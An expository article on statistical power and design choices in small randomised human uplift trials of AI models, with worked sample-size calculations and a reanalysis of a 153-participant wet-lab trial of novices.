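# Statistical Power in Small Randomised Trials of Expert Performance on Multi-Stage Tasks

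## What a human uplift trial is, and how power works

A human uplift trial is a study, usually randomised, of how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Uplift is the difference, or the ratio, between performance with the system and performance without it, and despite its name it can be negative. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work and customer service, and on tasks related to misuse, where the worry is that a model might help an untrained person do what only a specialist could do before. AI developers and governments use the results when they decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Many of the trials are small, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size.

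### The basic design

In a human uplift trial, researchers recruit people, randomly assign each to one of two arms, and give everyone the same task. Participants in one arm work with an AI model, usually with the internet as well, while those in the control arm have only the internet. The task normally has several stages, and graders score the results without knowing which arm each came from.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed this plan with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. An independent statistician generated the random allocation, with 77 participants in the arm with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and 76 in the internet arm. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five laboratory tasks. Two coordinators who had no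 role in scoring collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both arms before assessment so that assessors could not infer the arm from the order of arrival. The researchers had planned for about 75 people per arm, which would give 90% power under their assumptions. They found no significant difference between the arms in completion of the core tasks.

Participants in these trials know which arm they are in, because a chatbot has no convincing equivalent of a placebo pill. Only the graders and analysts can be blinded, so the measured effect includes any influence of participants' expectations about the AI system.

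### What random assignment secures

If participants chose their own arm, the keener and more technically able ones might tend to choose the AI system, and a higher average in that arm would be little evidence that the system helped. With random assignment, only chance makes the two arms differ before the work starts, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Random assignment also justifies the calculations below, because probability theory describes how much two groups are likely to differ by chance alone.

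Randomisation does not make the arms equal in any one trial, and large imbalances are much more likely when the trial is small. Suppose that 20 people sign up, ten of them strong and ten weak, and a computer randomly splits them into two arms of ten. The chance that one arm gets at least seven of the strong people is about 18%. With 100 people, half of them strong, the chance that one arm gets at least 70% of the strong people is less than 1 in 5,000.

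Randomisation does not prevent problems that arise after people are assigned to groups. Participants drop out, and those in the control group may secretly use a chatbot at home. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not having finished, because without them the two groups would no longer have been formed by chance alone. Randomisation also does not ensure that the volunteers resemble the people the decision concerns, or that the score measures the skill in question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials of this type, treats these as separate kinds of validity, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another.

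### Standard deviation, standard error and d

To illustrate the terms, suppose graders mark a task from 0 to 100. Without the AI system, people score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of one person's score from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 30 and 70.

The average of many people's scores varies less than a single score. Its typical error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With 50 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 20/√50, or 2.8 points. A trial compares two averages, and both vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference is larger. With 50 people in each group, it is 20 × √(2/50), or 4 points. If the researchers repeated the trial many times with new participants, about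 two thirds of the differences they observed would fall within 4 points of the true one.

If the AI system really adds 10 points and the scatter is the same in both arms, the standardised effect, written d, is 0.5. This is the difference between the two means (10) divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (20). Because d has no units, it can be used to compare a trial marked out of 100 with one marked out of 12. With a d of 0.5, the average participant with AI access scores higher than about 69% of the control arm. The advantage is noticeable, but scores in the two arms overlap a lot, so a person picked at random from the AI arm outscores one picked at random from the control arm about 64% of the time.

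### The significance level, and one or two sides

Chance will produce some difference between the arms even if the AI system has no effect. The researchers therefore need a threshold above which they will call a difference significant. They set it by choosing the significance level, α, which is the chance they accept of declaring an effect when there is none. With α at 5% and a test only for improvement, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or 6.6 points in the example.

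This is a one-sided test, with the whole 5% on the side of improvement. In a two-sided test, the researchers split the 5% between improvement and harm. Each significance threshold is then 1.96 standard errors, or 7.8 points, from zero, so the test is less likely to detect a real improvement. Misuse studies often test only whether access raises performance, and Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests for their success rates. A two-sided test is safer for a trial of office software, because an employer would want to know if the tool slows people down. Researchers have to choose before they see the data, because switching to a one-sided test after seeing which arm is ahead doubles the real α.

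### Power and the sample-size formula

The same example shows how power is calculated. If the true gain is 10 points, the observed differences scatter around 10 with a standard error of 4. The line at 6.6 is 3.4 points, or 0.85 standard errors, below 10, and about 80% of a bell curve lies above such a point. The trial therefore has 80% power, and the researchers would miss a real effect in the other 20% of cases. With 25 people per arm instead of 50, the standard error grows to 5.7 points and the line moves up to 9.3, close to the true gain of 10, so power falls to 55%.

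A designer runs this reasoning backwards, from the desired power to the number of people. Let δ be the true difference in points, σ the standard deviation and n the number of people in each arm. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Write zα for the number of standard errors between zero and the significance line (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test). Write zβ for the number of standard errors by which the true effect must clear that line to give the desired power (0.842 for 80%). The true difference then has to equal the two distances laid end to end:

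δ = (zα + zβ) × σ√(2/n)

Dividing both sides by σ turns the left side into d. Squaring and solving for n gives

n per arm = 2(zα + zβ)² / d²

The number of people needed per arm is found by adding the two z values, squaring the sum, doubling the result, and dividing by the square of the standardised effect. For d = 0.5 with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the sum is 2.487, its square is 6.18, and doubling that gives 12.37. Dividing by 0.25 gives 49.5, so the trial needs about 50 people per arm, or 100 in all. A two-sided test raises the requirement to 63 per arm. The formula assumes σ is known, but in practice researchers estimate it from the trial data, which adds about one person per arm.

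Because d is squared in the denominator, the required sample grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Halving the effect to d = 0.25 raises the requirement to 198 per arm. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. The estimate of σ matters for the same reason. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points rather than 20, the same 10-point gain is a d of 0.4, and a designer who recruited 50 per arm should have recruited 78.

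A stricter α also requires more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a level of 0.005 for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents, and advises planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 where no earlier results exist. With a two-sided test and 80% power, the formula then gives 296 people per arm for a d of 0.3 and 167 for a d of 0.4. The recommendation is defensible in principle, but the paper acknowledges that some teams will find its guidelines hard to meet and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

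### How large the trials are

Very few trials come near those numbers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led from the policy research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, about 16 separate studies. The samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A trial of the median size with two equal arms has 55 people in each, just enough to find an effect of half a standard deviation with the lenient one-sided test. At least half of the 16 studies could not have met the stricter standard.

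Studies of misuse are often smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists published studies, including a RAND exercise with 15 teams, a trial by the AI company Anthropic with 30 experts, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) with 100 experts and students. Gupta and colleagues' own study had 527 usable participants, divided among four subject domains and three groups, so each group within a domain held between 35 and 49. Power depends on the number of people on each side of the comparison, so a study's total number of participants can be a poor guide to its power.

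### Why they stay small

Recruitment is easy when the task is short and almost anyone can do it. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) recruited 400 people through an online platform, aiming for 80% power to detect a medium effect with α at 5%. Each participant worked for 20 to 40 minutes and received $4 or $8, so participants' pay totalled at most $3,200.

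Recruiting many participants is harder when a trial measures expert performance on a long task, because specialists in a narrow field are few and their hours are expensive. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study legal work but recruited law students, because practising lawyers were beyond the budget. The tasks also take many hours. Gupta and colleagues kept participants for six hours on the first day and brought one group back for four more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, participants worked for up to 13 hours. The laboratory trial asked for 156 hours from each person, about four full working weeks. Its participants were novices, and few established specialists could give that much time at any price.

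Vetting shrinks the sample further. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. They checked every registration by hand against limits on education and experience, and ended with 527 usable participants, about one for every 13 invitations. Blind grading also requires specialists. Four to six experts scored each piece of work, so each added participant meant several more rounds of expert marking.

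Misuse studies face a further limit on sample size that more money would not remove. Researchers who want to know what a model can do must let participants use it without its usual protections, and Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Each participant in such a study may see information the researchers would not want to circulate. Harmless stand-in tasks reduce this exposure but do not eliminate it. Doubling the sample to gain power doubles the number of people exposed, and an ethics board can reasonably ask whether the extra precision is worth it.

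In a February 2026 post, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took the undivided attention of a team of four for more than a year. That is about $12,400 per participant, but most of the cost was fixed, so a somewhat larger trial would not have cost proportionately more. The post's author, who helped set up the trial, thinks the scarce resource is skilled staff, not money, and expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run. Staff do seem to be the scarcer resource in trials with novices, but each expert recruited adds hourly fees, so money may well be the tighter limit in trials with experts.

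Some researchers have concluded that power is the wrong goal. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot they ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with five people per arm, which they acknowledge was too few for statistically significant results. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of where participants get stuck and how they use the AI system. Such records are valuable, and may be the best evidence a ten-person trial can produce. But σ in the formula already represents variation between people, and a larger sample overcomes it, so the objection is really about what researchers can afford. Without enough people, even a striking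 result is hard to interpret. In the pilot, three of the five participants with AI access completed the whole task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the AI system had made no difference to anyone, random assignment alone would have produced a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four.

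## Choosing the comparison and the difference that would matter

A power calculation requires a stated effect size, which designers can choose only after deciding what they are comparing. The difference between the arms depends on who takes part, what the control arm may use, whether the researchers compare everyone who had access to the model or only those who used it, and how they handle participants who drop out. Together, these choices define the estimand, the exact quantity the researchers want to estimate.

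The term "estimand" comes from medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a checklist for reporting trials, follows an international guideline on drug trials in listing five parts of an estimand: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference or a ratio) and the handling of events after randomisation, such as withdrawal. Hong and colleagues used the same guideline for their laboratory trial. Their main estimand was the difference between the arms in the proportion of participants who completed the three core tasks, counting everyone, including those who withdrew or broke the rules.

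### Who takes part

Participants should resemble the people the decision concerns. In misuse studies they rarely can, because nobody can recruit would-be attackers. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Low measured uplift can therefore mean a weak model or unpractised users. Researchers can select people for their AI skill, balance it between the arms, or train everyone. Hong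 and colleagues gave both arms four hours of training, but 40% of the AI arm still never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Untrained volunteers are the right sample for estimating uplift today, but if a model will stay available for years, well-trained participants are a better guide to what people will eventually do with it.

In an update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks with the highest expected uplift, and METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low. Recruiting more developers of the same kind would not correct this bias.

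### What the control arm may use

Most misuse trials compare an AI model with the internet alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that AI in search engines and AI-written web pages make it harder to keep such a control free of AI. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries with firewalls on the devices and the network. *LLM Novice Uplift* had participants use a search tab without AI summaries. These measures make the comparison clear, but they compare the model with an internet that ordinary users no longer have.

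A control arm without AI is the right comparison for estimating the total effect of AI. If the decision is whether to release a model when similar ones are already public, the natural control is the best existing model. A control arm with a human adviser would suit a trial of whether AI can replace a specialist. Paskov and colleagues found many different controls in use, and their interviewees wanted researchers to state which technology the new one replaces.

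Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative increase, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 5% of people can do a task without AI, and each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points. No single increase looks alarming, but together they quadruple the success rate to 20%. Small increases also require much larger trials to detect. Using the formula for success rates given below, a trial needs about 57 people per arm to detect the rise from 5% to 20%, and about 2,070 per arm to detect the last step from 17% to 20%.

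The model may change during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out partway through the eight weeks. If everyone in the AI arm gets the new model at the same time, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the estimand becomes the effect of a changing set of models over that summer. Unannounced changes are worse. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model start refusing more requests while its name stayed the same, and could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

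### Access, use and contamination

People given access to a model may not use it. OpenAI made use optional in its 2024 study, and a small share of the AI arm never sent the model a message. OpenAI defended the choice by arguing that real attackers might also dismiss the tool. The estimand is therefore the effect of access, which suits decisions about release because a developer controls access but not use. An employer who can require staff to use a tool may care more about the effect of use. Researchers cannot estimate that effect simply by dropping the non-users, because that would undo the randomisation.

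Non-use and contamination (control participants using AI anyway) both shrink the measured effect. Take the earlier example of a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, and suppose the model adds 10 points for anyone who uses it. If 10% of the AI arm don't use it, that arm gains 9 points on average. If 10% of the controls do use it, the control arm gains 1 point. The measured difference is then 8 points, or 80% of the full effect. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, it grows by a factor of 1/0.8², or 1.56, from 50 people per arm to 78. If the researchers stay with 50, power falls from 80% to 64%.

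*Intraoperative ultrasound-guided compared to stereotactic navigated ventriculoperitoneal shunt placement*, the protocol for a brain surgery trial, gives the general correction. If n is the original sample size, c is the share of controls who get the treatment, and t is the share of the treatment arm who go without it, the corrected sample size is n/(1 − c − t)². When c and t are both 20%, the corrected sample is 2.8 times the original.

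The correction restores power but leaves the estimate at 8 points. Dividing by 0.8 recovers the 10 points if assignment affects scores only through use of the model. But the standard error grows in the same proportion, from 4 points to 5, so the result is no more significant. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* therefore advises researchers to allow for non-adherence in the sample size, since they can rarely recover the lost power in the analysis. The formula also assumes that participants who switch are typical. If the controls who cheat are the ones who would gain most from AI, the effect is diluted more than the formula predicts.

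In the laboratory trial, 4 of 76 controls admitted to occasional AI use. This contamination rate is low, but it comes from self-reports in a closely supervised study. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials in mental health, found that about one control participant in eight typically received the active treatment. An unsupervised trial in which the treatment is a free website could easily have more contamination.

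Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate rooms or schedules, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Some would then remove those who cheated from the data. This is risky as the main analysis because, if the most resourceful controls are the ones who cheat, removing them weakens the control arm and exaggerates the uplift. A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as a real attacker or a professional would, but it also gives controls a reason to use a chatbot.

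### How to count people who leave

*A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* sets out the guideline's five strategies for handling events such as withdrawal. Under a "treatment policy" strategy, researchers use the outcome whether or not the event occurred. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, they estimate what the outcome would have been without the event. Under a "composite" strategy, they make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting anyone who withdraws as a failure. They can also use only the results up to the event ("while on treatment"), or restrict the question to people who would have stayed in either arm ("principal stratum").

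How a trial treats participants who leave can change whether its result is significant. Hong and colleagues' main analysis counted them as failures. On one of the five tasks, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the controls succeeded, and the difference just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). For a decision about misuse, the main analysis is the better guide, because real novices also give up.

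How a trial counts people who leave also affects the sample size it needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual allowance for losses: divide the required number by the share expected to stay. A study that needs 100 people and expects to lose 20% therefore recruits 125. This works if those who leave are also left out of the analysis. If they are counted as failures instead, they dilute the effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which required 75 people per arm, and aimed to enrol 80 per arm to cover losses. One person in six left. If the planned rates had held among those who stayed, the rates over everyone would have been 15.7% and 33.8%, and the trial would have needed about 96 people per arm for the same power.

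Neither allowance helps if the two arms lose different numbers or different kinds of people. In METR's developer trial, one participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

### Differences and ratios

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers can subtract the two success rates (the risk difference) or divide them (the risk ratio). The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. For example, if the success rate rises from 1% to 2%, the risk ratio is 2 but the risk difference is one percentage point.

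The sample-size formula changes slightly for success rates. If a share p of people succeed, the variance of one person's result is p(1 − p), so the success rates themselves determine the scatter. With p₁ for the control arm and p₂ for the AI arm,

n per arm = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The table applies this formula with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio | People per arm |
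|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | about 1,800 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | about 340 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | about 62 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | about 16 |
| 40% | 41% | 1 point | 1.03 | about 29,800 |

The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which is rough for groups as small as 16. Even so, readers can't interpret "powered to detect a doubling" unless the designer gives the control arm's rate.

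The risk difference suits decisions that depend on how many more people will succeed, such as an employer's choice of software or a government's estimate of harm. If 1,000 people attempt a task, a rise from 1% to 2% adds 10 successes and a rise from 40% to 80% adds 400, although the risk ratio is 2 in both cases. The ratio is useful for applying a result to a setting with a different success rate. If a laboratory task is easier than the real one, the difference measured in the laboratory will probably not hold outside it, but the ratio might. A constant ratio is still an assumption, and it must fail at high rates, since nothing can double a success rate of 60%. Ratios are also unstable when very few controls succeed, because one more success in the control arm can halve them.

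*LLM Novice Uplift* reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls. That ratio is consistent with an increase from 2% to 8% or from 20% to 83%, which would call for very different responses. Researchers should report both groups' success rates so that readers can calculate either the ratio or the difference.

### The smallest effect that matters

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for clinical trials, recommends a target difference that at least one key group considers realistic or important. A realistic difference and an important one can be quite different numbers. Hong and colleagues based their planned difference of 21.6 percentage points on pilot simulations, so it was an estimate of what they would find. In its post on the trial, METR gave 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. A difference of 15 points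 might be enough to change policy, but a trial with 75 people per arm and the planned control rate would have had about 67% power to detect it, not 90%.

A risk model is the most direct way to find a difference that matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency expects 200 people a year to attempt some harmful task with a model's help, and would demand stronger safeguards to prevent ten extra successes a year. The smallest difference that matters is then 10/200, or 5 percentage points. If the agency thinks that only half of those who succeed in the trial would succeed in reality, the figure for the trial rises to 10 points. The inputs are uncertain, but people can debate each one separately. A business can similarly work out how much time a tool must save to cover its price.

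Where no model exists, researchers can get the number by asking experts which result would lead them to recommend a different policy. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but those predictions don't show what difference would change their recommendations. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested surveying decision-makers and specialists before a study starts, including about what its results would imply for the real world.

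A policy threshold can also determine what difference would matter, as developers' capability thresholds are meant to, if it refers to something a trial can measure. OpenAI had no agreed figure in 2024, so it chose a score of 8 out of 10 as its level of concern. It found small, non-significant gains but could not say whether gains of that size were dangerous.

Many designers default to Jacob Cohen's conventional values of d, which are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. Because d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, these labels don't measure the effect's practical consequences. A 10-point gain is a medium effect (d = 0.5) among mixed volunteers whose scores have a standard deviation of 20, but a large one (d = 1.0) among carefully selected specialists whose scores have a standard deviation of 10.

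The labels are especially misleading when the danger comes from a few high scorers. Suppose only a score of 90 or more is worrying, and the controls average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. About 2.3% of them reach 90. A "small" effect of 0.2 raises that share to 3.6%, and a "medium" effect of 0.5 raises it to 6.7%, nearly three times the share among controls.

### Choosing α by the costs of error

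With α at 5% and power at 80%, the chance of missing a real effect is four times the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. That is reasonable if false alarms do more damage. OpenAI argued that in evaluations of model risk, missing a danger may do more damage than a false alarm, because the test is meant to work as a tripwire.

Raising α from 5% to 20% substantially increases the power of a small trial. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power falls from a d of about 0.70 to 0.48. If the true d is 0.5, power rises from 55% to 82%.

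One harmless model in five would now fail the test. False alarms delay useful products and lead to safeguards that block legitimate scientific questions, and people will stop taking the alarms seriously if they are frequent. But a much stricter threshold, such as the α of 0.005 from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, would raise the smallest detectable d to about 1.03 with 25 per arm and a two-sided test. The trial would then fail to detect most effects that anyone worries about.

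Whether the looser test is worth using depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common dangerous models are. Suppose 100 models are each tested with 25 people per arm, and ten give a real uplift of d = 0.5 while the rest give none. At an α of 5%, the trials would on average raise 4.5 false alarms and miss 4.5 of the ten dangerous models. At 20%, they would raise 18 false alarms and miss 1.8. The looser test raises about five extra false alarms for every miss it prevents, so it is better if a miss is more than five times as harmful as a false alarm. If α can take any value, expected harm is lowest at about 2% when the two errors are equally harmful, 11% when a miss is five times as harmful, and 33% when it is twenty times as harmful.

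These inputs are guesses, and a developer could choose them to suit itself. But a fixed 5% threshold also implies a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and nobody has to defend that judgement because it is unstated. To prevent convenient guesses, the developer should publish the weight it gives each kind of error, α and the intended power before the trial starts. Otherwise, a company that wants to release a model would have reason to prefer a strict test after seeing a p-value of 0.1.

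The harm from each error also depends on the decision. METR's post on the laboratory trial points out that a developer that keeps control of a model can tighten its safeguards after release if a later trial finds a problem. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot take them back, so a miss does more harm and a higher α is easier to justify. With a fixed number of participants, though, changing α makes one error less likely only by making the other more likely. In the example with a true d of 0.5 and an α of 20%, going from 25 to 50 people per arm cuts the chance of a miss from 18% to 5% without increasing false alarms.

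## Tasks with several stages: the wet-lab trial of 153 novices

Many of the most important tasks have several stages, and a person who fails any stage fails the task. The success rate for the whole task depends on the success rate at each stage and on whether the same people tend to pass every stage. Both affect how many participants a trial needs.

### How stage rates multiply

Stages are independent if passing one does not change a person's chance of passing the others. When they are, the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of participants who complete every required stage, is the product of the stage rates. If 50% of the control arm pass each of three stages, 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) pass all three. If the AI system raises each stage rate to 60%, the end-to-end rate rises to 21.6%. Each stage rate has then grown by a factor of 1.2, and the end-to-end rate by a factor of 1.2³, or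 1.73.

The table extends the example to longer tasks, using the sample-size formula for success rates with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

| Stages | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | about 300 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21.6% | 9.1 points | 1.7 | about 210 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 4.7 points | 2.5 | about 290 |
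| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 6.2 | about 1,700 |

As stages are added, the required sample falls at first, because the gain compounds faster than the base rate shrinks. Beyond three stages it rises again, because hardly anyone finishes. With ten stages and 1,000 people per arm, the expected number of successes would be one in the control arm and six in the AI arm.

These figures assume that the AI system helps at every stage. If it helps at only one of three, raising that stage's success rate from 50% to 60%, end-to-end success rises only from 12.5% to 15%. A trial would need about 2,340 people per arm to detect that change, compared with about 300 if it tested the stage directly. If only 5% of people can pass one of the stages, with or without AI, help at the other stages cannot raise end-to-end success above 5%.

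### When the same people pass every stage

Stages are seldom independent, because able and persistent people tend to do well at all of them. If exactly the same half of the participants pass every stage, three 50% stages give an end-to-end rate of 50%, not 12.5%. For two stages with success rates p and q and a correlation ρ between them,

end-to-end success = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With both rates at 50% and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 35%, compared with 25% for independent stages.

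A positive correlation between success at two stages raises the base rate of end-to-end success but makes gains at each stage compound less. If AI lifts the success rate at both stages from 50% to 60%, end-to-end success grows by a factor of 1.44 when the stages are independent, 1.30 when the correlation is 0.4, and 1.2 when the same people pass both. A designer who wrongly assumes independence will expect too few successes and too large a risk ratio.

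The correlation between two pass-or-fail results also cannot reach 1 when their pass rates differ. If 55% pass one stage and 12% pass the other, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.33, because at most 12% can pass both. A designer therefore can't simply apply a pilot's correlation to a trial with different pass rates.

### Comparing only those who get far

When few people finish, it is tempting to compare the arms at the last stage among those who reached it. This breaks the randomisation.

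Suppose each arm has 100 people, half of them strong and half weak. In the control arm, 80% of the strong and 20% of the weak pass stage one, so 40 strong and 10 weak people go on. In the other arm, the AI system raises only the weak people's pass rate, to 60%, so 40 strong and 30 weak people go on. At stage two the system makes no difference, and 60% of the strong and 20% of the weak pass in either arm. Among those who reached stage two, 26 of 50 controls pass (52%), compared with 30 of 70 in the AI arm (43%). The AI system appears to do harm at stage two, even though it has no effect there, because more weak people reached that stage in the AI arm.

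Statistical adjustment for skill removes this bias only if researchers have measured whatever determined who reached stage two. The safe comparison includes every participant and counts those who never reached stage two as failures, which gives 30% against 26%. Researchers who need to measure performance at the late stage itself can supply the earlier work ready-made and have every participant attempt that stage. This takes extra hours, and the trial no longer shows how early mistakes affect later stages.

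### How the trial worked

The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 illustrates all of these problems. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

The five tasks used low-risk materials to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began with a preparatory task, measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately. The core sequence was growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample. Staff gave each participant the objective but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included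 irrelevant ones. They could make unlimited attempts and work on several tasks at once. Each task had a success criterion and an easier milestone.

The researchers registered the design before participants started work. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the start, but before they knew who was in which arm. In the plan they replaced the original test, which relies on a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test, because too few people had succeeded for the approximation to hold. After the trial they also lowered the success threshold for virus production, because participants had received too little material to meet the original threshold reliably. Both changes are easier to trust because the researchers were still blinded when they made them.

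The tasks in the core sequence depended on each other only in part. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but staff supplied the DNA for that task, so someone who had failed at cloning could still produce virus. End-to-end success meant that the same person had met all three criteria by the end. The tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which anyone working alone would also have to do, so the trial's end-to-end rates probably overstate what the same novices could do outside it.

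### Rebuilding the sample-size calculation

The researchers based their plan on simulated success rates for the three core tasks. They assumed success rates of 53% in the control arm and 58% in the AI arm for cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% for cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production. They also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, and apparently treated cloning as independent of both.

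For the control arm, the formula for two correlated stages gives

0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.321

Multiplying by 0.585 for cloning gives 18.8%, which is the published figure. The same steps for the AI arm give 0.461 × 0.855 = 39.4%, one percentage point below the published 40.4%.

The simple formula for comparing success rates gives 73 people per arm to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% power. A common variant, which pools the two arms to estimate the variance when AI has no effect, gives the published 75. Using 39.4% instead of 40.4% raises this to about 82, so a small error in one input adds seven people per arm. If the stages had all been independent, the planned rates would have been 13.0% and 31.2%, and the trial would have needed about 87 people per arm.

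The expected gain came mainly from cloning and virus production, where the researchers assumed that AI would add 27 and 21 points respectively. They assumed only 5 points for cell culture.

The median forecasts mentioned earlier, 12% without AI and 27% with it, were more cautious than the plan. They come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. With those rates and 75 people per arm, the trial would have had about 75% power.

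The superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%, and the virologists' were 30% and 40%. The trial would have had about 45% power to detect the first difference and about 36% to detect the second, so it would probably have missed the effect if either group had been right. The survey came too late to change the design, since the forecasters' first contact with the trial team was in August 2025. A survey a year earlier would have given the trial team good reason to recruit more people or choose an easier outcome.

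### The result

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the one-sided p-value was 0.759. The table compares the planned rates with the observed ones.

| Task | Planned, control | Planned, AI | Observed, control | Observed, AI | Observed risk ratio (95% interval) |
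|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI arm also did slightly better on the two tasks outside the core sequence, with rates of 82% versus 78% on the preparatory task and 10% versus 7% on the final measurement task. None of the differences on individual tasks was significant in the main analysis, but the AI arm finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

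The planned control rates for cloning and virus production were more than three times the observed rates. For cell culture, the planned control rate was almost exactly right and the planned rate for the AI arm was too low, although Hong and colleagues write that the task proved easier than expected.

There were so few successes that two more in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With five successes among the controls, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a p-value below 0.05, a success rate more than two and a half times that of the controls.

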